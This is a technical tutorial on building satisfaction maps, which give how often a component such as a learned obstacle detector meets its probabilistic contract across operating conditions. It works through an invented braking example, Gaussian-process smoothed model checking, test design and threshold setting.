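# Mapping how often a component meets its contract across operating conditions, with actively chosen tests

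## What a satisfaction map is and why one number is not enough

A satisfaction map gives the probability that a component meets its specification under each set of operating conditions. The component might be a camera-based obstacle detector, a flight controller or any other part whose performance varies from one run to the next. The map's axes are measurable conditions such as speed, lighting, wind or sensor noise. Engineers estimate the map by fitting a statistical model to the results of tests, often run in simulation.

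Two research communities have worked on the problem. Computer scientists who verify probabilistic models want to know how the probability of a behaviour changes with the model's parameters. Control engineers want to know, for example, at which vehicle masses a controller stops meeting its requirements. Machine learning makes the problem more pressing, because a neural network can perform well on average but very poorly under some conditions, and the average doesn't show which ones.

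### Contracts

The specification is a contract, which consists of an assumption about the conditions and a guarantee about what the component achieves when the assumption holds. Engineers use contracts to check the parts of a system one at a time and then combine the results. If they retrain the neural network, they need to retest only the network.

Learned components often have no contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty of analysing systems that contain machine learning to this lack of specifications, since unit tests and modular design both start from a specification. One remedy is a perception contract, which bounds the outputs a perception module may produce over some part of its environment. Researchers have built such contracts from data for vision-based lane keeping and automated landing.

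Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) use automatic emergency braking as an example in *ScenicProver*, a tool for verifying systems with learned parts. The perception system's contract requires the reported distance to the car ahead to be accurate to within a set error. The control system's contract requires the car to brake fully whenever that distance falls below a danger threshold that depends on speed. The vehicle's contract requires full braking to cut the speed by a given amount. Together, the three contracts imply that the car keeps its distance.

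A learned detector will sometimes miss, so a guarantee that must hold on every run is of little use. The contracts considered here instead require the guarantee to hold, under the stated conditions, with at least a minimum probability, such as 0.99, called the threshold.

In the logic that Vin and colleagues use, as in most work on contracts, a run satisfies a contract if the guarantee holds or the assumption fails. A run outside the assumed conditions therefore counts as a success whatever the component did, and many such runs inflate the measured satisfaction rate. The tester can avoid this by fixing the conditions first and scoring only whether the guarantee holds.

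### Counting successes

The satisfaction probability is the probability that one run under fixed operating conditions meets the guarantee. Runs under the same conditions still differ because some factors always remain random, such as wind gusts, road texture, and the noise in each camera frame.

Statistical model checking estimates this probability directly. The tester runs the system many times, checks each run against the guarantee, and reports the fraction of successes with a confidence interval. Each run is like the toss of a biased coin, so the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, whose statistics are well understood. Ordinary probabilistic model checking instead computes the probability from a mathematical description of the system, which becomes impractical when the system has too many possible states.

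Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, surveyed the default methods in current tools and found that many produce wrong intervals more often than their stated confidence level allows. Where the user fixes the number of runs in advance, five of the eight tools used a method with a proven guarantee. Where the user fixes the precision and the tool decides how many runs to make, only two of ten did. The usual cause is the textbook interval based on the normal approximation. If every run passes, that interval has zero width, so ten passes out of ten would imply a pass probability of exactly 1. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution. To estimate a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, it needs at most 9,701 runs, against 18,445 for the other common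 sound method, the Okamoto bound.

In either case, the result is one number with a margin of error. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, apply the same idea to controllers built from neural networks, and their certificate has a typical form: with confidence at least 1 − δ, the probability of meeting a scenario that violates the specification is at most ε. A scenario here is a random draw of starting states and disturbances from a distribution that the analyst chose, and the certificate applies to that distribution as a whole.

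### An invented braking example

The following example is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic short. (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, present a published counterpart, an automatic braking study with the object detector YOLO11 in the CARLA driving simulator.)

A car must stop before an obstacle. A learned detector reports the obstacle at a distance that varies from run to run, following a normal distribution with a mean of 80 − 10n metres and a standard deviation of 5 metres, where n is the sensor noise on a scale from 0 to 4. At a speed of v metres per second, the car needs 0.5v + v²/12 metres to stop. The first term is the distance it covers in the half second before the brakes act, and the second is the braking distance at a steady deceleration of 6 m/s².

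The run is a success if the detector reports the obstacle at a greater distance than the car needs. The satisfaction probability is therefore

p(v, n) = Φ((80 − 10n − 0.5v − v²/12) / 5),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. Take a speed of 20 m/s and a noise level of 3. The detector reports the obstacle at 50 metres on average and the car needs 43.3. The spare 6.7 metres are 1.33 standard deviations, and Φ(1.33) is about 0.91.

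That formula, for all v and n, is the satisfaction map of this component. If the contract sets the threshold at 0.99, the boundary is the curve of speeds and noise levels where p equals 0.99, and in this example we can solve for it. At 15 m/s the car meets the contract at every noise level up to the maximum of 4. At 20 m/s it does so only up to a noise level of about 2.5, and at 25 m/s only up to about 0.4.

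Real testers have no such formula and must reconstruct the map from the outcomes of individual runs. The example is useful because we know the right answer and can see how far any shortcut departs from it.

### How the average misleads

The simplest shortcut is to average over the conditions the car will meet. Suppose these are six combinations of speed and noise, weighted below by how often each is expected to occur. Such a set of weights is called an operating distribution.

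| Speed (m/s) | Noise | Share of use | Satisfaction probability | Failures per 1,000 runs overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 0.5 | above 0.9999 | 0.0 |
| 15 | 3 | 0.1 | above 0.9999 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.3 | above 0.9999 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.07 | 0.909 | 6.4 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.861 | 3.5 |
| 25 | 3 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 5.0 |

The weighted average is about 0.985, but at 25 m/s with a noise level of 3 the car fails to stop in time on about 998 runs out of 1,000. That combination makes up half a percent of the driving and a third of the failures. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that the detector is nearly good enough and needs a little more training.

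The average can improve while a dangerous condition stays the same. If the developers repaired the detector so that it always succeeded at 20 m/s and noise 3, the average would rise to about 0.992 and pass a threshold of 0.99, but the car would be as dangerous as before at 25 m/s and noise 3.

The average also depends on the weights as well as the car. If the same car is driven on faster roads, with 22.5% of its driving at 25 m/s and noise 1, 4.5% at 25 m/s and noise 3, and correspondingly less at 15 m/s, the average drops to about 0.917 although nothing in the detector has changed. Tests drawn in proportion to use will also rarely cover the worst conditions. With the original weights, a hundred random runs have a 61% chance of including none at 25 m/s and noise 3.

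The average is still the right figure for predicting how many failures a fleet will have, provided the weights are correct, but not for deciding where the car may drive.

The braking study by Vin and colleagues shows the same limit. Their simulated radar fails more often when the car ahead is narrow, and their simulated laser sensor fails more often in rain or snow. The analysis uses this knowledge by relying on makers' guarantees for 35% of the cases and testing only the rest. After eight hours, it yields a lower bound of 94.59% on the probability that the car keeps its distance, compared with 91.55% from testing the system as a whole. But this is a single bound for the entire mixture of weather and traffic, so a reader cannot tell whether the remaining failures are spread across conditions or concentrated in snow behind motorcycles.

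With a map, the developers of the invented car could respond to the bad corner directly, for instance by limiting the speed to 15 m/s whenever the noise reaches 3. Such a restriction is part of the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions under which a system is designed and permitted to operate. According to BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), which follows the engineering standard SAE J3016, an ODD can include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features.

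ISO (2023) has standardised the format for describing an ODD, and regulators have begun to require one. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft United Nations regulation on automated driving, lists what a manufacturer must describe, including road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). To set the limits of an ODD, a manufacturer needs to know how performance varies with each condition, and a satisfaction map is one source of evidence.

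### From a number to a function

Bortolussi, Milios and Sanguinetti (2014), in *Smoothed Model Checking for Uncertain Continuous Time Markov Chains*, observed that ordinary statistical model checking starts from a fully specified model, whereas in fields such as biology the parameters are never known exactly. Instead of estimating a single probability, they defined and estimated a satisfaction function, which assigns to each parameter value the probability that the model with that value has the desired property. The satisfaction map is the same function.

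Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues defined it again for control systems in *Closed-Loop Statistical Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems Subject to Parametric Uncertainties* (2017). Their parameters are physical, such as an aircraft's mass and inertia, and they assume that the range of each is known in advance. For example, an aircraft's weight lies between its empty weight and its maximum takeoff weight. More recently, *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (2026) fits an approximation over a whole range of parameters to estimates from statistical model checking, because exact calculation at each point takes a lot of computation for larger models.

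### Why not test every point on a grid

The obvious way to get a function is to lay a grid across the operating conditions, run a separate test campaign at each point to estimate how often the component meets its contract there, and join up the results. This works, but it takes too much testing to be practical for most systems.

Under a single condition, 299 runs without a failure are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the satisfaction probability is at least 0.99. If the true probability were below 0.99, the chance of N passes in a row would be less than 0.99 to the power N. The smallest N that brings this bound down to 0.05 or less is 299, which gives 0.0495. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson interval gives the same answer when every run succeeds.

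A grid of 20 speeds by 20 noise levels has 400 points, so 299 runs at each point makes 119,600 runs. At one minute per simulation, that takes 83 days on one machine. A third axis with 20 levels, such as lighting, would raise the total to almost 2.4 million runs.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if no run fails. A test planned from the start to allow one failure at a point needs 473 runs there instead of 299. Near the boundary, failures are common even where the component is good enough. At a condition where the true probability of a pass is 0.995, the chance of 299 straight passes is only about 22%. The 95% confidence also applies to each point separately, so if a hundred of the 400 points lay just below the threshold, about five of them would pass by luck.

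Much of this effort is wasted because the grid method treats each point as if it had nothing to do with its neighbours. In the braking example, the car stops with near certainty at 15 m/s and noise 1, so a tester who has seen that hardly needs another 299 runs at 15 m/s and noise 1.2. Quindlen and colleagues object that each repeated run at one condition uses part of the test budget that could have gone to a different condition. *Bayesian Statistical Parametric Verification and Synthesis by Machine Learning* (Bortolussi, Sanguinetti and Silvetti, 2018) likewise calls repetition over a grid "highly inefficient" and proposes estimating the function directly.

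### Gaussian processes in outline

Most methods for doing so use a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. It assigns weights to the smooth curves that the map might follow, with more weight on the more plausible ones. Each test result lowers the weight of the curves that fit it badly. The curves that keep substantial weight agree closely near the tested conditions and differ more elsewhere. Their weighted average at any point is the prediction there, and their spread is the uncertainty. More exactly, the function's values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution, which makes the calculation practical.

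What links one point to another is the kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two conditions go together. A common choice is

k(x₁, x₂) = exp(−‖x₁ − x₂‖² / ℓ²),

where ‖x₁ − x₂‖ is the distance between the two conditions and ℓ is the length scale. The kernel equals 1 when the two conditions coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length scale sets how fast it falls, and so how far a test result carries. (Many textbooks write 2ℓ² in the denominator, so length scales from different programs are not always comparable.)

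With the noise held fixed and a length scale of 5 m/s, the kernel value is 0.85 between speeds of 20 and 22 m/s, 0.37 between 20 and 25 m/s, and 0.02 between 20 and 30 m/s.

A normal variable can take any value, but a probability must stay between 0 and 1, so the usual solution is to fit the Gaussian process on an unbounded latent scale and convert the result to a probability with a function such as Φ. In the braking example, the latent value is the fraction inside Φ, which is 1.33 at 20 m/s and noise 3.

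Suppose that before any tests the latent value at every speed has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that testing at 20 m/s establishes a value of 2 there. (Real tests never give an exact value, but the principle is the same.) At 22 m/s the prediction becomes 1.70 with a standard deviation of 0.52, so the engineer has learned a lot about a speed that nobody tested. At 25 m/s the prediction is 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.93, which is not much better than a guess. At 30 m/s the prediction is 0.04, and the standard deviation is back at 1.00. A latent value of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half, so the map returns to that starting assumption, with its original uncertainty, at speeds far from any data.

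Estimating a whole curve together can take far fewer runs than estimating each point separately. In a model of an epidemic, Bortolussi and colleagues estimated the probability that the disease dies out within a given period, as a function of the infection rate. Their method, smoothed model checking, recovered the whole curve from 2,000 runs, ten at each of 200 infection rates. The conventional estimates they plotted for comparison took 5,000 runs per point.

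The map relies on neighbouring conditions behaving alike. For the class of models in the 2014 paper, it has been proved that the satisfaction function varies smoothly with the model's parameters if the model's rates do too and depend on its state only through polynomials. No such theorem covers a neural network processing road images. A detector's performance may well decline gradually as noise increases, but it could also collapse at one particular angle of the sun, so a tester has to treat smoothness as an assumption to be checked. Bortolussi and colleagues warn in their later tutorial that the approximation is typically poor for functions with jumps when observations are limited.

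The fitted surface can also be wrong on steep slopes, even where the function is smooth. When the 2014 study varied infection and recovery rates together, the fitted surface looked much like one built from 5,000 runs per grid point, but it was too low in a region where the true probability changed very quickly. The kernel used a single length scale, although the function was smoother in some regions than in others. This is a problem for safety work because the boundary of acceptable performance often lies on a steep slope. In the braking example, at a noise level of 3, the satisfaction probability drops from 0.91 to 0.002 between 20 and 25 m/s.

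The length scale is therefore worth checking when judging a map. If it is too long, good results at low speed inflate the predictions at high speed. If it is too short, each test gives almost no information about other conditions, and the number of tests needed rises back towards that of the grid. Software normally chooses the value that makes the observed results most probable. Quindlen and colleagues use a kernel with a separate length scale for each axis, since performance may be far more sensitive to speed than to, say, vehicle mass. The uncertainty in each prediction is also used to build sampling rules, which are scores for choosing the next condition to test.

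## Choosing the conditions, the pass criterion and the threshold

Before the first run, the tester has to decide which conditions the map will show, what counts as a pass and how high the satisfaction probability must be. Changing these decisions later may require more runs, because the earlier ones may not contain the information needed for the new choice.

### Axes and averaged-out variation

The tester can deliberately set any factor that affects a run as an axis of the map, hold it fixed, or let it vary at random within each run. In one example from Quindlen and colleagues, four drones carry out fire surveillance in wind. Wind speed and direction are the axes, while the time each task takes varies at random.

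The map averages over whatever varies inside the runs, so the distribution chosen for those factors is part of the result. Suppose that the tester in the braking example leaves sensor noise off the axes and maps speed alone. The satisfaction probability at speed v becomes

p̄(v) = Σ w(n) p(v, n),

where the sum runs over the noise levels and w(n) is the share of runs at level n. To keep the arithmetic short, let the noise level be either 1 or 3.

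| Assumed share of runs at noise 3 | Highest speed that meets the 0.99 threshold (m/s) | Satisfaction probability at that speed when the noise is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 23.4 | 0.07 |
| 5% | 20.6 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 19.6 | 0.95 |

The car is the same in every row. A map with both axes would allow 23.6 m/s at noise 1 and 18.7 m/s at noise 3, so each one-axis map sets the speed limit too low in clean conditions and too high in noisy ones. The limit in the first row is the worst, because at that speed the car fails to stop on about 93 of every 100 noisy runs.

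The weights may also depend on speed. If driving faster shakes the camera and blurs the image, the tester needs a separate noise distribution for each speed. A tester without a good estimate of the distribution can fix the noise at its worst level, 4. The resulting limit is safe at any noise level on the scale, but is only 15.7 m/s.

Averaging makes most sense for factors that change quickly and that nobody could use to restrict operation, such as individual gusts of wind. Fog or a dirty lens can last for a whole journey and affect every run during it, so such factors belong on an axis if the budget allows.

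### Where candidate axes come from

A useful axis affects performance, can be set in a test and can be measured in use. A limit on sensor noise, for example, helps little if the car cannot estimate that noise while driving.

Published taxonomies of operational design domains are a good source of candidate conditions. ISO 34503, the standard for road vehicles, sorts conditions into three groups: scenery (such as road type, lane markings and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rainfall, particles in the air, illumination and connectivity) and dynamic elements (other road users and the vehicle itself). It does not cover test procedures or monitoring requirements for these attributes, so the tester still has to check that each candidate can be set and measured.

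*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) groups the conditions for aircraft into environmental parameters, operational parameters such as altitude and pitch angle, and system health. None of ISO's three groups corresponds to system health, which covers worn parts and failed sensors. These could matter as much to a detector as the weather.

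The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, asks applicants to define operating parameters for the learned component and trace them to those of the whole system where possible. The component often needs additional parameters, such as the brightness and contrast of a camera image or the blur caused by vibration. EASA also expects specialists to review the parameters, their ranges and how they depend on one another. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises the agency for giving only limited guidance on deriving the component's operating assumptions from the system's. The rules are still developing. EASA took comments on a third issue of the paper until August (EASA, 2026) and has proposed formal specifications in response to the EU's AI Act.

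These lists are much too long for any map. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) suggests merging related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, and then checking that merging them has not hidden a dangerous difference.

How the tester describes a situation can change whether the system passes. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) used traffic recorded on German motorways to compare simulations of each manoeuvre as recorded with simulations rebuilt from a few parameters. When they left out the sideways speed of a car cutting in and treated its lane change as instantaneous, the simulated driver had less time to react and often failed runs that it had passed with the recorded movement. For a car braking ahead, the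 parameters from the UN regulation on automated lane keeping mostly caused the opposite error, with the driver passing many runs that it had failed with the recorded movement. The best choice of parameters depended on the driver model and the pass criterion.

They recommend that manufacturers should have to justify the set of parameters they use. They don't conclude that more parameters are always better, since each one makes the space harder to cover. Replaying some recorded scenarios alongside the parameterised ones is a practical way to check that set.

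### Screening for influential parameters

Screening is a cheap set of early runs that shows which candidates matter. The Morris method starts from several random combinations of conditions and changes one parameter at a time. For parameter i, each change gives an elementary effect,

EEᵢ = (f(x + Δeᵢ) − f(x)) / Δ,

where f is the measured performance and x + Δeᵢ is the condition x with parameter i increased by Δ. The average absolute effect measures the parameter's overall influence. The standard deviation of the effects is large when the influence is non-linear or depends on other parameters. With r starting points and k parameters, the method needs r(k + 1) evaluations, which makes 130 for ten starting points and twelve parameters.

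Sobol indices, which divide the variance of the output among the parameters and their interactions, are more precise but need many more evaluations. *A Mathematical Model of Hematopoiesis during Systemic Infection* (2025), which models blood-cell production with many inputs, uses Morris for this reason. It describes the usual sequence as running Morris first, then Sobol on the remaining parameters. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) notes that Sobol indices also require a single numerical output and independent parameters. Weather parameters often violate the second requirement, because heavy rain and poor light tend to occur together. The same paper describes sequential bifurcation, which changes parameters in groups and splits only the groups that have an effect. This saves runs when few parameters matter, but opposite effects within a group can cancel out.

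Screening parameters by pass or fail can easily discard one that matters. In the braking example, raising the noise from 1 to 2 has no visible effect at 15 m/s, where the car nearly always stops in time, but at 25 m/s it cuts the satisfaction probability from 0.86 to 0.18. The spare stopping distance is a better measure because the same increase in noise shortens it by 10 metres on average at every speed. However, it varies by 5 metres from run to run, so the tester should average several runs before and after each change, or use the same random seeds for both.

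### Categorical conditions

Road type, camera model and type of obstacle have no natural order, so there is no distance between their values for the kernel to use. Sometimes a measurable quantity can replace the category. Stefani and colleagues give the example of replacing times of day with ranges of illuminance. They leave out categories that have no such equivalent.

For categorical conditions, the simplest option is a separate map for each category. This is easy to defend and makes it obvious when a category has only a few runs, but tests on asphalt then do nothing to improve the map for gravel roads. A joint model instead multiplies the ordinary kernel by an estimated correlation between categories, so that tests in one category inform the estimates for similar ones. *Active Learning of Computer Experiment with both Quantitative and Qualitative Inputs* (2025) tested ways of locating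 a boundary with mixed inputs, starting from nine runs. Choosing the later runs adaptively located the boundary more accurately than fixing all the runs in advance, though no adaptive method was best throughout. The examples were small test functions, so they are weak evidence for a detector with dozens of obstacle types.

### What each run returns

The pass criterion has to match the guarantee in the contract. This sounds trivial, but de Gelder and Op den Camp's results show how much depends on it. They ran 3,620 simulations of cars cutting in front of a driver model that follows the UN lane-keeping regulation. If failure meant a collision, there were 349 failures. If it meant letting the time to collision fall to 1 second or less, there were 2,249. (The time to collision is the time left before impact if both vehicles keep their course and speed.)

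A criterion that looks stricter can also miss accidents. With a second driver model, meant to represent a careful human, 538 runs ended in a collision but only 457 failed the time-to-collision test. The test covered only vehicles in front, so it missed some cars that hit the simulated vehicle from the side without ever being ahead of it.

Each run can return either a pass or fail result or a safety margin, whose sign shows whether the run passed and whose size shows how close it was to the boundary between passing and failing. One contract in Quindlen and colleagues' paper requires a controlled system to stay within 1 unit of its reference path for 40 seconds. The margin is 1 minus the largest deviation from that path during the run.

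A pass/fail result only requires the test bench to detect violations reliably. It also suits guarantees that have no obvious margin. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network that detects runways. They varied the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway, and recorded only whether the network missed the runway.

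To compute a margin, the tester must measure the relevant quantity accurately and continuously throughout the run. The margin also needs a sensible value after a failure. If the simulator stops at the moment of impact, the tester cannot tell whether the car needed one more metre or thirty. When the contract has several requirements, the tester must put their margins on comparable scales before taking the smallest. The extra work is usually worthwhile because a margin carries more information per run, and the tester can convert it to pass or fail later but cannot recover it from a log of only passes and failures.

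### Deriving the threshold

The threshold should follow from what the whole system must achieve. Suppose the braking car may fail to stop for an obstacle at most once in 100,000 hours of driving and has to brake for one once in 1,000 hours. It can then fail on at most one occasion in 100, which gives a threshold of 0.99. More generally,

threshold = 1 − r / (d × q),

where r is the tolerable rate of accidents, d is the rate at which the component is needed, and q is the probability that its failure leads to an accident. If a second sensor prevents nine out of ten of these accidents, q falls from 1 to 0.1 and the threshold to 0.90. If that sensor works only half the time in heavy rain, the threshold there is 0.98. One contract may therefore need different thresholds in different parts of the map.

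Estimating q is the hard part. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points to fault trees, which trace an accident back to its possible causes, and event trees, which follow a failure forward to its possible outcomes. It also notes that reducing risk by 10% in the most hazardous scenario can be worth more than reducing it by 90% in a harmless one. That is a reason to set a higher threshold at high speed, where collisions do more harm.

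When several components must all work, the designer divides the allowed failure probability among them. This works because the probability that at least one fails is never more than the sum of their individual failure probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. If perception and control together may fail on 1% of occasions, the designer could allow 0.7% for perception and 0.3% for control, which gives thresholds of 0.993 and 0.997.

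Stricter thresholds take many more tests to verify. At a single condition, supporting a threshold of 0.99 with 95% confidence takes 299 straight passes, while 0.999 takes 2,995 and 0.9999 takes almost 30,000. If the calculation produces a threshold that no realistic budget could verify, adding a backup sensor may be cheaper than more testing.

### Why the threshold needs a tolerance band

The closer a condition's satisfaction probability is to the threshold of 0.99, the more runs the tester needs to tell which side it lies on, and no fixed number of runs is enough for every condition. After N runs, the standard error of a measured success rate near 0.99 is about 0.1/√N. For the gap between the true probability and the threshold to equal two standard errors, the tester needs about 1,600 runs if the gap is 0.005 and about 40,000 if it is 0.001.

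The tester should set a band of pass rates within which either verdict is acceptable. Otherwise, a procedure that looks for uncertain conditions could use all its tests on a few that are very close to the threshold. For safety work, the band should lie above the contract's threshold. If the threshold is 0.99, for example, the band could run from 0.99 to 0.995. The procedure must then reject conditions below 0.99 and should accept those above 0.995. Either verdict within the band is safe, though rejecting a condition there gives up some usable operating range.

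Such a band often covers only a small part of the map. At noise 3, the braking car reaches 0.99 at 18.7 m/s and 0.995 at 18.3 m/s, so the band is less than half a metre per second wide. Where performance declines more slowly, the same band could cover a large part of the map, so it helps to convert a proposed band into units of speed or noise before agreeing to it.

### Ranges and the first batch

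The ranges should extend somewhat beyond the intended limits of use. If the braking tests stopped at 20 m/s, the boundary at low noise would lie outside the map. Kaakai and colleagues give an aviation example: a component designed for take-off speeds up to Mach 0.4 would encounter heavy cargo aircraft that take off faster. ISO also advises testing outside the ODD, in case someone uses the system where it was not designed to work.

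Some combinations of parameter values can be left out. EASA notes that the range of one parameter may depend on the value of another. Stefani and colleagues used such dependencies in a study of aircraft collision avoidance. For example, when two aircraft are seconds from their closest approach, a large altitude difference can no longer turn into a conflict. Removing such combinations cut the space to be verified by about 60%. Stefani and colleagues exclude a combination only if it is provably impossible or uncritical, which is a sensible rule for a map too.

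The first batch of runs should cover the whole space, because nobody yet knows where the boundary is. A Latin hypercube is a common choice. It divides each axis into as many intervals as there are runs and places one run in each interval. With 20 runs over speeds from 10 to 30 m/s and noise from 0 to 4, each 1 m/s interval of speed and each 0.2 interval of noise contains one run. A Sobol sequence (named after the same person as the Sobol indices, but otherwise unrelated) also fills the space more evenly than random points.

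When test points are spaced very evenly, the estimated length scale tends to come out too long, which is the more dangerous error in a safety map. This happens because, without close pairs, the data contain little evidence of rapid change. *Distance-distributed design for Gaussian process surrogates* (Zhang, Cole and Gramacy, 2018) tests how well small designs recover the known length scales of generated functions. Random points did about as well as Latin hypercubes, and in up to five dimensions both beat designs that keep the points as far apart as possible. The paper proposes designs with a deliberate mixture of distances between points. Adding a few close pairs to a Latin hypercube is a simpler precaution.

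Advice on the size of the initial batch varies. One rule of thumb is ten runs per axis, though Zhang and colleagues say it has had mixed reviews. *Global Fitting of the Response Surface via Estimating Multiple Contours* (2019) cites a recommendation to use 25% to 35% of the total budget when finding boundaries. With two axes and a budget of 400 runs, the first rule gives 20 runs and the second gives 100 to 140. *Initial Design Strategies and their Effects on Sequential Model-Based Optimization* (2020) found that about 10% worked best for finding the single best point of a function, which requires much less exploration than tracing a whole boundary. Quindlen and colleagues, who used margins, started with 50 of their 450 runs.

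Pass/fail results justify a batch size towards the upper end of the range, because each run gives little information. If every run in the batch passes, the tester has learned almost nothing about the boundary and should add harder conditions until some runs fail. The budget should also reserve runs for checking the finished map.

### Simulation, recordings and physical tests

In simulation, the tester can set every modelled condition, repeat it with new random seeds and run dangerous cases safely. However, the tester can only choose axes that the simulator represents, and a setting such as noise level 3 may not correspond to anything a real camera produces.

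With recorded data, the tester can select conditions but not set them. Data accumulates quickly for common conditions, while rare ones remain without any. De Gelder and Op den Camp used motorway recordings that contained no near-collisions, so they moved the simulated vehicles closer together to create some. EASA allows applicants to fill gaps in image data by altering existing images or adding synthetic ones. Recordings work best for a component that only observes, such as a detector, because recorded traffic cannot react when a controller brakes differently.

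Physical tests use the real sensor and brakes. On a test track, testers can choose the speed, the obstacle and the distance, but they usually have to wait for fog or low sun. Each run takes time and staff, so few teams could do hundreds of runs at a single condition. A practical approach is to build the map in simulation and check it at selected points with physical runs. This is possible only if the map's axes are quantities that testers can also set or measure on the track.

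## Fitting the map from pass/fail results

After the first batch of runs, a tester who records only passes and failures has a table of the conditions tested, the number of runs at each and the number of passes. Smoothed model checking, the method behind the epidemic curve described earlier, turns this table into a satisfaction map. The table is its only input, so the method works with a driving simulator or a test bench as well as with a biological model.

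### The method step by step

The tester runs the component m times at each of n conditions. If the satisfaction probability at condition xᵢ is p(xᵢ), the number of passes kᵢ follows a binomial distribution. The method writes p(x) as Φ(g(x)), where g is the unknown function on the latent scale, and gives g a Gaussian process prior. For any candidate g, the probability of the observed counts is then proportional to

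∏ᵢ Φ(g(xᵢ))^kᵢ · (1 − Φ(g(xᵢ)))^(m − kᵢ).

Multiplying the likelihood by the prior and rescaling gives the posterior, the distribution over functions given the test results. At any condition, tested or not, the posterior gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the latent value, and Φ converts these to the probability scale.

The formula uses the counts directly. If a tester first converted ten passes out of ten into an estimated rate of 1, the fit would fail because the corresponding latent value is infinite.

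There are two common ways to do the final conversion. Bortolussi and colleagues' 2018 tutorial applies Φ to the mean and to the ends of the interval. Piho and Hillston's *Active and sparse methods in smoothed model checking* (2021) averages the probability over the whole latent distribution, which with Φ gives Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)). The results can differ a lot where data are scarce, so anyone judging a map needs to know which one it plots. With μ = 2 and σ = 1, the first method gives 0.977 and the second 0.921, while the 95% interval runs from 0.52 to almost 1.

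### How the prior affects the result

The amplitude of the kernel is the standard deviation of the latent value before any tests. With a mean of 0 and an amplitude of 1, every satisfaction probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. If a component then passes all m runs at a single isolated condition, the probability that it meets a threshold of 0.99 there is 1 − 0.99^(m+1). This probability is only 10.5% after 10 passes. It takes 298 passes to reach 95%, one fewer than the 299 in the classical calculation.

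Each condition needs fewer runs when results from neighbouring conditions also count as evidence about it. Suppose the component also passes ten out of ten runs at a second speed. The probability would stay at 10.5% if the kernel treated the two speeds as unrelated, but would rise to 19% if it treated them as identical, because the results would then count as twenty passes. A realistic kernel gives a probability between these two values.

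A larger amplitude makes the map much more optimistic after a few passes. With an amplitude of 3, ten straight passes give a probability of about 70% that the component meets the threshold, and about 90 raise it to 95%. This happens because at this amplitude the prior puts 44% of its weight on satisfaction probabilities below 0.01 or above 0.99, and a few passes rule out the low ones. Software often fits both the amplitude and the length scale to the results, so any description of the map should include both fitted values.

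### Approximating the posterior

If each test returned a measurement with normally distributed error, the posterior would be normal and have an exact formula. With pass/fail results, the posterior isn't normal, because multiplying a normal density by powers of Φ makes it non-normal. A prediction then requires an integral over the latent values at all n tested conditions, and that integral generally has no closed form.

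The usual remedy is to replace the true posterior with a normal distribution that resembles it. Three methods of choosing that distribution are common.

The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian at the posterior's peak, matching the curvature there. It is simple and fast, but it ignores the posterior's shape away from the peak.

Expectation propagation, which Bortolussi and colleagues use, replaces the binomial term for each condition with a normal-shaped factor and improves the factors one at a time. It removes the factor for one condition, puts the exact binomial term in its place, and calculates the mean and variance of the result. It then sets the new factor to reproduce that mean and variance. The algorithm cycles through the conditions until the factors stop changing.

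Variational inference searches among normal distributions for the one that differs least from the posterior, as measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. It does this by maximising a lower bound on the probability of the observed results. This is an ordinary optimisation problem, so the method is easier to adapt to large data sets.

The single condition with ten passes out of ten is a useful test because the exact answer is available for it. The prior has an amplitude of 1.

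| Method | Latent mean | Latent standard deviation | Probability of meeting 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.59 | 0.58 | 10.5% |
| Expectation propagation | 1.59 | 0.58 | 10.0% |
| Variational inference | 1.58 | 0.56 | 9.0% |
| Laplace | 1.47 | 0.55 | 5.7% |

The exact posterior has a longer tail towards high values. The Laplace approximation is centred on the peak and misses much of that tail, so it underestimates the probability of meeting the threshold by nearly half. This error is on the safe side, but it would lead the tester to run more tests than necessary.

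Expectation propagation reproduces the mean and standard deviation exactly for one condition, but only approximately for many linked conditions. Bortolussi and colleagues cite extensive studies that found it very accurate, but warn in their tutorial that the statistical guarantees of smoothed model checking hold only up to this approximation.

### What the smoothness theorem covers

The theoretical justification for the method relies on a theorem about continuous-time Markov chains. These models jump between states at random times, at rates that depend only on the current state and the parameters. In an epidemic model, for example, the state is the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people, and the jumps are infections and recoveries.

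Bortolussi and colleagues proved that the satisfaction function is infinitely differentiable if the rates vary smoothly with the parameters and depend on the state only through polynomials. The property must also be one that a run of limited length can settle, such as "the epidemic ends between day 100 and day 120".

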